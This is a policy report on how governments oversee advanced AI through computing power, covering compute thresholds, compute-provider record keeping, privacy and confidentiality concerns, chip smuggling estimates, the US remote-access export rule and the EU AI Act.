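# International Standards for AI Compute Oversight That Protect Privacy and Confidentiality

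## What is AI compute oversight, and what secrets does it touch?

AI compute oversight is the supervision of advanced artificial intelligence through the computing power ("compute") it needs. Developers train and run the most capable AI systems on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. An authority that knows who owns those chips, who rents them and how much work they do can check what developers report against the hardware they use. Several governments already have laws that refer to compute, typically by setting a compute threshold above which a legal duty applies.

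The chips, the customers and the customers' parent companies are often in different countries, and the records of their dealings contain information that people, firms and states would rather keep private. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments explore international standards that preserve privacy and confidentiality as part of the answer, but left the details, especially the legal ones, to later work.

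### Why governments look to compute

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number of steps measures the size of a training run. AI accelerators, the chips that do this arithmetic, are specialized for performing huge numbers of operations in parallel. Leading examples are Nvidia's data-center GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

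Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, introduced in 2022, for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. The largest known run as of mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to the research group Epoch AI. Under the same assumptions, it would occupy about 300,000 H100s for 90 days. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

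Training also takes data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those, and nobody can easily call the copies back. Compute is different. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave four reasons why it suits regulators:

- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it stands in an industrial building that needs permits and a power supply.
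- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else off it, if necessary by unplugging the network.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their rated speed.
- Few firms supply it.

A few companies still dominate the AI chip supply chain. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines needed to produce them. Nvidia's designs accounted for over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But this concentration does not reveal where every chip ends up. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought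 the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Compute also appeals to regulators because the alternatives are weak. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, scientists cannot yet read a model's inner workings well enough to prove much about them to another party. But a party could verify the amount of compute, and its split between training and running models, now or in the near future.

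Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that this approach has limits. Each year, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability and can buy more operations per dollar. Better ways of splitting a run across sites could also make very large data centers less necessary. The researchers still expected the most capable models to keep needing enormous amounts of compute, so the approach works better for overseeing the leading developers than those who catch up a few years later. They also noted that a satellite image may show a data center but not what runs inside it. To learn that, a government needs the owner to monitor the machines and report, which is where oversight starts to involve secrets.

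### One training run, from chip maker to regulator

Some AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly rent their chips. The chip maker knows what it sold and to which direct buyer, but its sales records don't show what the buyer later does with the chips, such as renting them to a developer. The public knows much less. Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI infers the mix from revenue, prices and the company's remarks on its earnings. To estimate who bought the chips, Epoch AI combines Nvidia's disclosures with analysts' figures and the buyers' capital spending.

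The chips go to a compute provider, a firm that makes large-scale computing available to AI developers, whether outside customers or its own staff. "Cloud company" is the everyday term, but it leaves out firms that keep their chips for themselves. What the developer runs there is a workload, a computing task on particular hardware, such as training a model or answering users' questions with it. The provider needs a good deal of information just to send a bill and keep the machines healthy. Heim and colleagues went through providers' privacy policies and talked to providers to find out what they hold:

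| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, IP addresses | Yes, though customers can fake much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes |
| Machine measurements | How busy each accelerator and its memory are | At some providers |
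| Contents of the workload | Code, data, training settings | No, by design |

A compute provider can infer some of what a customer is doing without opening any files. For example, if tens of thousands of linked accelerators work at a fairly constant rate and exchange little data with the internet, they are probably training a large model.

The customer knows the rest: its code, training data, safety test results and plans, and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The regulator knows only what is public and what the law requires the others to disclose. Public facts can mislead it. For example, SpaceXAI owns the data center Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user, so a regulator with only a register of owners would link the site to the wrong developer.

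Sometimes the compute provider and its customer are the same firm, so no independent provider stands between developer and regulator. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably run mostly on chips their parent companies own. Heim and colleagues saw an unusually strong incentive for such firms to report falsely, since their provider and developer sides both gain from fast progress. They suggested extra outside scrutiny and whistleblower schemes.

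### Four roles for compute providers

Governments already require banks to check their customers and keep records to stop money laundering. Heim and colleagues proposed a similar system for compute providers, who would have four roles.

**Securing** means protecting the models and data in the provider's care, for example by stopping thieves from copying a model's weights. **Record keeping** means retaining selected, high-level information about who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a system to its developer after an accident. **Verifying** means checking a customer's claims against its actual usage, such as a claim that it trained several small models rather than one large model that would fall under stricter rules. **Enforcing** means restricting access, for example by withholding the chips for a very large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

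These roles were not equally practical in 2024. Heim and colleagues rated record keeping and cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible. They thought ordinary security was adequate against opportunists but not against well-resourced experts. A provider could not confirm finer details, such as which dataset was used to train a model, without looking at the customer's code or data. Trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that even the machine's operator cannot look into, might remove that need. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists them as needing research and development before regulators could rely on them for AI accelerators.

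The roles also affect secrets differently. Securing protects them, while record keeping collects them in a store, and Sastry and colleagues warned that such stores attract attackers. Verifying may require looking more closely at what the customer is doing.

None of the four roles by itself involves sending anything to a government. Heim and colleagues treated reporting as a separate step. They thought that in many cases a provider should keep its records in house and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. For a very large training run, a regulator might instead routinely require a report. Reporting gives the customer's information to a party other than the provider it chose and signed a contract with.

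### Three kinds of secret

Privacy concerns personal data, which is information about identifiable people. A provider that runs know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who its customers are and who owns or controls them, may hold names, phone numbers, identity documents, bank details and the places staff log in from. These people may fear the provider, criminals who break into its files, and governments, particularly foreign ones. The fear of governments has some basis. Heim and colleagues cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens and companies to assist intelligence work when directed, and 2022 US surveillance orders for access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

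They also argued that a narrow scheme would affect few individuals. Only a small number of customers train frontier models (the most capable of their day), nearly all of them are companies, and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protect people much more than they protect companies. This argument is persuasive as long as the scheme stays narrow. The leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a provider that inspected every workload would spend much of its effort on workloads from other customers.

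Commercial confidentiality covers weights, code, training data and business plans. A developer may fear its own provider, which can also be a rival. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its compute from Google, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) records, and Google builds competing models. A developer may also fear the regulator, mainly because officials could leak what they learn to competitors or foreign governments. The compute total can be a trade secret too. Sastry and colleagues note that it helps a rival estimate the cost of matching a model, and that only a few of the developer's employees know some of the details regulators want. Providers also have secrets, including the location, capacity and operation of large data centers.

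Compute oversight touches state secrets partly because governments are also customers of compute providers. Some providers hold classified government data, and military data centers are especially sensitive to disclosure. A country's stock of compute also has strategic value. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal other sensitive information. A state with such secrets fears rival states and anyone who might pass the facts on to them, such as a foreign provider or an international inspector. It may also see verification as interference in its domestic affairs.

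A single record can contain personal information, commercial secrets and state secrets. For example, a log entry might include an engineer's login, 60,000 accelerators busy for 90 days, and the address of a site that a defense ministry also uses. Deleting the engineer's name protects their privacy but leaves the commercial and state secrets in place. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could learn about trends from aggregated, anonymous usage data, but in a country with one or two large developers, a national total comes close to identifying them.

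### Degrees of harmonization

Harmonization means bringing different countries' rules close enough that one set of practices satisfies them all. Governments can also choose looser forms of cooperation. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, sorts international regulatory cooperation into 11 forms, which the Open Data Institute describes as ranging from full integration under joint institutions to informal exchange of information. Four degrees of cooperation are enough to distinguish the proposals for compute.

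Under **identical rules**, every country would require the same report for training runs of the same size. The Open Data Institute uses the GDPR, which the EU made for all its members, as its example of this end of the scale.

With **shared technical standards under different laws**, countries would agree on methods, such as how to count operations or record a customer's owners, but each would keep its own thresholds and penalties. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes a similar goal, in which national laws can differ as long as their structure lets a company reuse its compliance work across countries.

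Under **mutual recognition**, countries keep their own rules but accept checks made under each other's. A provider that passed an audit in Japan would not face a second one in France. In 2013, the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation* noted a shift from complete harmonization toward flexible options like this. Thorough arrangements are rare, though. The OECD names the European Union and the Trans-Tasman arrangement between Australia and New Zealand as exceptions, and finds that countries elsewhere have mostly chosen the easiest forms of co-operation.

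With **information exchange alone**, regulators tell each other what they find, and a firm still has to satisfy each country separately.

According to the Open Data Institute, full harmonization can greatly reduce friction for companies but gets harder as more countries join, while exchanging information requires little of governments but may reduce friction only a little. Mutual recognition may require countries to share only a certificate that a check took place, whereas information exchange can send the findings themselves across a border, along with any secrets in them. Governments can combine the approaches, and the OECD's later principles, as APEC summarizes them, treat the various forms of co-operation as complementary. Two countries could adopt the same method of counting operations without sharing customer records.

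## Why might separate national schemes fail?

Every form of cooperation requires governments to spend time or give up some control over their own rules, so they need a reason to think separate national schemes would fall short. There are four main arguments that they would. Customers and providers might move to countries with laxer rules. One customer might spread its work over several providers, none of which sees the whole. Chips in one country can serve users in another. A provider with data centers around the world may face duplicate or conflicting duties.

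### Moving to a laxer country

Heim and colleagues warned that a country acting alone could drive customers and providers to places with lighter rules. It would then lose market share and, with it, the ability to notice new risks. The riskiest projects would have the most reason to leave, and some governments might welcome them, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes.

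A developer could respond to one country's compute oversight by relocating its whole business or, much more easily, by sending its workloads to a foreign data center. There is little evidence that oversight has caused either. Heim and colleagues called for more research on the question, and there is still no clear public example of an AI developer or a data center moving because of oversight.

The closest examples of companies moving to avoid compute oversight involve other rules or other motives. The data-analysis company Palantir moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami and, according to PYMNTS, named Colorado's coming AI law as a potential burden in its securities filings. But Palantir stayed in the United States, and the filings do not show that the law caused the move. Data centers are also spreading in Latin America. The New Republic points to renewable power, cheap land, closeness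 to the US and politicians who favor deregulation. Power and land could explain the growth even without lighter rules.

The best statistical evidence concerns privacy law. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) tracked data-center openings in 158 countries. By the end of 2024, 71 of these countries had adopted limits on sending personal data abroad at least as strict as the GDPR's. In most countries, openings did not measurably change after the law tightened, but in economies weighted toward consumer-facing industries, they rose by about a third. There was no spillover into neighboring countries. Cryptocurrency-mining centers, which these laws do not affect, showed no response, so a general push for data centers probably does not explain the increase.

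The study is some evidence that strict digital regulation need not drive data centers away. But limits on sending data abroad give companies a reason to compute at home. An oversight duty gives some of them a reason to compute elsewhere, so the study cannot show how a developer would respond to supervision.

Customers react quickly when they expect to lose access altogether. In November 2026, Chinese AI companies hurried to secure Nvidia capacity because they feared new US limits on remote use, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). But a ban is a much stronger motive than a duty to file a report.

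Moving abroad might also be harder than companies suggest when they lobby against regulation. The online essay *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* notes that a leading developer would need to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it. Under US export rules, moving controlled chips abroad counts as an export even if nobody sells them, and the president could use emergency economic powers to block the financial transactions. One reader objected that a company could move to Europe and keep using American data centers, but that would leave the US government with much of its leverage. But the argument depends on a president willing to use these powers, and it does not apply to a small country that lacks such leverage over its developers.

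### Spreading work over several providers

A compute threshold is easy to apply if one provider hosts the whole training run, but if several providers each host a part, each might see an amount below the threshold.

Heim and colleagues argued that the scale of frontier training limits this problem. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so they suggested setting the threshold just above the compute used for the largest existing models. If the threshold is 10^26 operations and the next model needs 10^27, the developer would have to split training among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one. Few companies have that much capacity to rent out, and coordinating so many without anyone noticing would be difficult.

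The protection is weaker for runs just over the threshold than for the very largest runs, because it depends on the ratio of a run's size to the threshold. At the same threshold, a run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 operations, would need at least six providers, while a run of 2 × 10^26 would need only three.

Whether separate national schemes fail also depends on how well training works across distant sites. Developers can train several copies of a model at once on different data and regularly combine what the copies have learned. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, reported that newer methods often need up to 500 times less communication between the copies. OpenAI and Google had already used several data centers to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. Startups had trained models with about 10 billion weights on chips on different continents, though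 these models performed worse than others of similar size. The researchers were unsure whether such methods could keep up with the frontier.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that training across many sites would lose very little efficiency. This is a pessimistic assumption rather than a finding, chosen so that the paper's plans for checking treaties would still work if the technology developed badly for inspectors. If the assumption is correct, a developer in the example above would still need more than ten providers, but it could choose from many small data centers instead of a few giant ones, so oversight would have to cover the small ones too.

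Kryś and colleagues disagree with skeptics who conclude that compute oversight is hopeless. They argue that better methods change where developers can use chips but do not reduce the number they need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one such skeptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require controlling the world's entire computing infrastructure.

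One provider can fairly easily spot a run spread over its own data centers. Kryś and colleagues expect a run spread over several providers to be difficult to detect unless the providers share information. A national law could require domestic providers to do so, but it would miss any part of the run that took place abroad. Regulators would need to recognize the same customer in different countries' records and add up its compute in the same units. Sharing those records could expose customers' plans and raise antitrust problems, so Heim and colleagues wanted providers to have a secure way to compare them without revealing more than necessary.

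### Chips in one country, users in another

Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how companies in one country can use chips located in another. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that the company built data centers across the region with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. Those customers could not legally buy the most advanced chips, but they could rent them as long as the hardware stayed outside China. US rules generally permitted such rentals, subject to limits on end use and checks against sanctions lists, until a US rule of November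 2026 that was meant to end them.

Megaspeed's rental business is well documented, but the allegation that it also routed chips into China is unproven. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2025, while Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Free Malaysia Today reports that two Chinese companies installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, but that link does not prove that the chips came from Megaspeed.

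On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, its parent company and its subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand on a trade blacklist, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026). This was an administrative decision, not a court verdict. Singapore had investigated the company in 2025, and Malaysia was investigating a local subsidiary. Megaspeed said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

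Even if Megaspeed broke no rule, no single country was well placed to see the whole business. The US controlled the exports, Singapore hosted the headquarters, Malaysia hosted data centers, and many of the users were in China.

Separate national schemes can also miss smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling, and it appears only when someone compares the two countries' records.

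Several groups have tried to estimate how many controlled chips have been smuggled into China. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, drew on press reports and searched three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for controlled chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI combined two methods. It started with about 300,000 H100-equivalents in known cases of diverted or missing chips and adjusted for undetected smuggling, and it separately estimated sales by dealers inside China.

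| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled into China (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are less independent than they look, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10% to 80%. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, likewise says that the ten or more schemes uncovered by prosecutors and journalists set only a minimum. None of these totals include chips that Chinese companies rent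 abroad.

### Duplicate and contradictory duties

A large provider may have its headquarters in one country, a data center in another and a customer in a third. If all three governments want to know about a large training run, the provider may have to run three identity checks, count the operations in three ways and file three reports. This is possible but expensive, especially for small providers, and Heim and colleagues worried that heavy requirements could strengthen the companies that already dominate the market.

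Contradictory duties are a worse problem than duplicate work, because providers cannot resolve them by spending more. One government may order a provider to hand over a record that another country's privacy law forbids it to release. Such conflicts already exist in cloud computing. In 2018, for example, the US passed the CLOUD Act after struggling to get data that American providers stored abroad. Common technical standards would reduce duplicate work, but they would not settle which government has the right to see a record.

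Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a trade-off between this fragmentation and the risk that companies exploit differences between countries. He expects groups of countries with similar interests to harmonize their rules, but expects competition over AI to hinder them.

### The case for acting separately

A country that dominates supply may not need anyone's agreement. The US and its allies control the making of advanced chips and, as Heim and colleagues noted, could refuse to export them to countries without adequate oversight. The November 2026 rule took effect immediately, without a treaty, and TechSpot reports that it affects data-center operators anywhere in the world. Renting out compute can give a government more control than selling chips does. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that a provider can suspend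 a customer's access at any time, whereas a sold chip is hard to get back.

Export controls can still limit a rival's share of computing power when some chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about a third of China's total but only 3% of the world's. But most US-designed chips sold abroad are also made abroad and may pass through several resellers, which makes it difficult for US officials to intervene, according to Tavenner. They need help from places like Singapore and Malaysia. Export controls also work only while the US and its partners lead in chips, and overusing them could damage the American chip industry.

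Differences between countries' rules also let researchers compare results. This is useful because nobody knows yet which threshold or reporting duty works best, and Heim and colleagues expected thresholds to need constant revision as algorithms improve. Kässi and Lehdonvirta, for example, could study the effects of privacy laws only because countries had adopted laws of different strictness at different times.

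Any flaw in a common standard would also be repeated in every country that adopted it. For example, if every country applied its threshold to each provider separately, a training run split across providers could go unnoticed everywhere. If the rules differed, one country might catch part of it. Companies could also focus their lobbying on a single standard, which might be slow to change once many governments had signed up.

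### Which functions need common rules?

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offered four tests for whether an issue needs international rules: whether harm crosses borders, companies can exploit differences between countries, some governments lack the capacity to act alone, and national systems need to work together. They found that international rules had strong benefits for overseeing compute providers but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution and data privacy.

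The case for common rules on provider oversight is strongest where one country's records are useless without another's. Regulators need a shared way to identify customers and their ultimate owners so they can tell when two accounts belong to the same company, and a shared way to count operations so they can add up a run that crosses borders. They also need an agreed channel for asking each other about suspicious cases, but they need not routinely exchange every customer's records.

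A country can decide alone who may buy the chips it exports, but it needs the host country's help to check where they are and who uses them. Penalties, licensing, the choice of regulator and the inspection of domestic data centers can remain national. Thresholds can too, at least until there is better evidence that developers relocate to avoid them, as long as each country records compute in a form the others can use.

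## What do existing national rules require?

Most laws that refer to compute are meant either to make AI safer or to deny technology to rival countries. Safety laws, such as the EU's AI Act, measure compute by the number of operations in a training run and require developers of very large models to tell regulators or the public about them. Technology-denial laws, such as US export controls, restrict rival countries' access to computing power or know-how. The main one, the US rule of November 2026, measures compute by the capacity a data center supplies and places duties on the compute provider.

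The US rule uses total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's speed as its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule and purpose | Trigger | Who must act | What goes to whom | What protects the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule, 15 CFR 744.24 (denial) | A data center supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau | Chip exporters, resellers, data-center owners and operators | License application to the Commerce Department | Export-control law generally bars public release of license information |
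| EU AI Act (safety) | Training used more than 10^25 operations | Model developer | Notice to the European Commission; technical documents on request | Article 78 confidentiality duty |
| California SB 53 (safety) | Training used more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Model developer | Safety documents to the public; incident reports to the state | Redactions; exemption from public-records law |
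| New York RAISE Act (safety), from January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's | Model developer | Safety documents to the public; incident reports to the state | Redactions |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (safety) | Training used at least 10^26 operations, plus other criteria | AI company | Results of risk management to the Ministry of Science and ICT | Trade-secret exemption in freedom-of-information law |
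| China's interim registration duty (denial) | Export of a listed AI technology | Exporter | Advance registration with the commerce authorities | Officials' general duties of confidentiality |

### US safety rules that did not last

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required AI developers and owners of large computing clusters to report to the federal government. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They had to describe their training plans, the ownership and protection of the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power. This requirement applied to clusters that were in a single data center, had fast internal connections and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second.

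Officials could have used both sets of reports to compare what developers said about their training runs with the hardware available to those developers. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and no federal safety threshold based on compute has replaced it.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department also proposed the closest thing the US has had to a general know-your-customer rule for the cloud. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to identify foreign customers and the people who ultimately owned the accounts. Providers would have had to keep records of names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and login IP addresses for two years after an account closed, and certify their procedures to the department each year. They would also have had to report within 15 days when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

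Critics objected on privacy and competition grounds. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so the checks would have reached Americans too and created new stores of identity data that hackers could steal. The duties also applied only to American providers and their resellers, so foreign customers who disliked them could rent elsewhere. Small providers would have had to spread the cost over fewer customers. The proposal would have exempted providers that ran an approved program to deter abuse.

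The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. Revoking Order 14110 removed the basis for requiring reports on AI training, but the customer-identification requirement rests on an older order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The department could therefore revive identity checks without new legislation.

### The November 2026 remote-access rule

The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the legal gap behind rental businesses like Megaspeed's to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. BIS concluded that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and repeated that view in 2014.

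BIS narrowed the gap with an interim final rule, RIN 0694-AK50, which took effect on November 19, 2026, though BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from countries of concern renting enough US-designed chips to train advanced models. (The document uses "super intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order directs.) BIS's (2026) press release says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked on this unusual arrangement, according to Stan's (2026) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

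The rule regulates rentals of computing power by controlling the supply of chips. Anyone who exports, resells or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies covered by the rule. That is about 760 H100s, or a little over 1% of the number that Heim and colleagues estimated for a training run of 10^26 operations.

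If a Japanese operator rents 700 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, the total is about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Renting out 100 more raises the total to about 12.6 million, and the rule applies. The subsidiary's address in Singapore makes no difference, because the test is where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

Putting the extra 100 chips in another building may not avoid the threshold either. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and says the method of aggregation is a key issue for public comments. Because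 the definition depends on connections between data centers, a customer that rents 700 chips from each of two unconnected operators might stay below the threshold at both. Safety thresholds have the same weakness when a developer splits a training run.

The duty continues after the chips arrive. An operator that starts with domestic customers and later takes on a large Chinese customer needs a license at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule also covers US-origin chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

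Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very probably true, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. Operators therefore have a strong reason to investigate their customers. BIS expects data centers to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. The result is a form of know-your-customer (KYC) screening for any data center that uses the chips, wherever it is, without the fixed list of records that Commerce proposed in 2024.

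An exclusion for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see, may require even more information. BIS considers these systems less dangerous. A Chinese online retailer can rent many chips for recommendations without triggering the license requirement, but training a general-purpose model on the same chips would trigger it. To rely on the exclusion, an operator must be able to tell the two workloads apart or trust what the customer says.

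The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from publicly releasing license applications and related information unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest, though Congress can still obtain this information. That provision applies to the government's files and doesn't limit how long an operator in Japan or Brazil keeps its customers' ownership records, or whom it shows them to.

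### Existing services and five more countries

Data centers that already supplied covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable. Operators had reason to think the rentals were lawful, because BIS's published opinions since 2009 had treated cloud access as outside export controls.

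The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because BIS sees a high risk that dealers there will divert them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption may reduce diversion if US officials can supervise American companies more easily, but it also gives those companies an advantage unrelated to how carefully they or their competitors check customers.

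The US is relying on pressure to get other governments to help. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in its export-control system. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship advanced US-made AI chips. After the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in November 2026, the Malaysian government urged data centers to cut links with them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*.

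Two other US measures address the same concern by regulating chip sales. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, including their subsidiaries elsewhere. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of some exports to China itself. The conditions include independent laboratory testing of the chips and customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access.

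The November rule also removes most of an earlier attempt to control chips worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere, with rules that varied by country group. It also added a control on exporting the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this AI Diffusion Rule. Removing the control on weights makes one kind of international inspection easier, at least in principle, because a US developer might otherwise have needed an export license to give a foreign regulator a copy of such a model.

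### Bills in Congress

Congress had not enacted a law on remote access or chip security by early December 2026, though both ideas have wide support. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items directly, with its own licenses and penalties (Crowell & Moring, *House passes Remote Access Security Act to limit adversaries' remote access*, 2026). After the House vote, it went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). An earlier version passed the House but died in the Senate without a vote, according to Caixin Global's *US House passes bill to curb China's cloud access to AI chips* (2026), which also reported industry concerns about privacy and the cost of stricter identity checks.

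The bill would still matter now that BIS has acted on its own. A future administration could withdraw the November rule, and a company could challenge it in court by citing BIS's old opinions. A statute would give the agency clear authority over the rental itself, so a license requirement would no longer have to depend on a transfer or change in use of the chips.

The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. A July 2025 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed several acceptable methods. Inspectors could count the chips on site, an American company in continuous control of them could certify that none were missing, or a trusted server could estimate a chip's distance from how quickly it responds to a signal. These methods expose different amounts of information, and the company's certificate might reveal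 little more than that all the chips are there.

In July 2026, senators planned to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over chip exports, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported the plan but warned that much was still undecided. The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was still a bill in early December.

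### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's compute threshold applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the California and Korean thresholds. The developer can argue that its model is less risky than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

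A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can often know this before training ends, because training takes a lot of planning, including allocating compute in advance. Developers must also prepare technical documents that cover the model's design, the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, can request the documents. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

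These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

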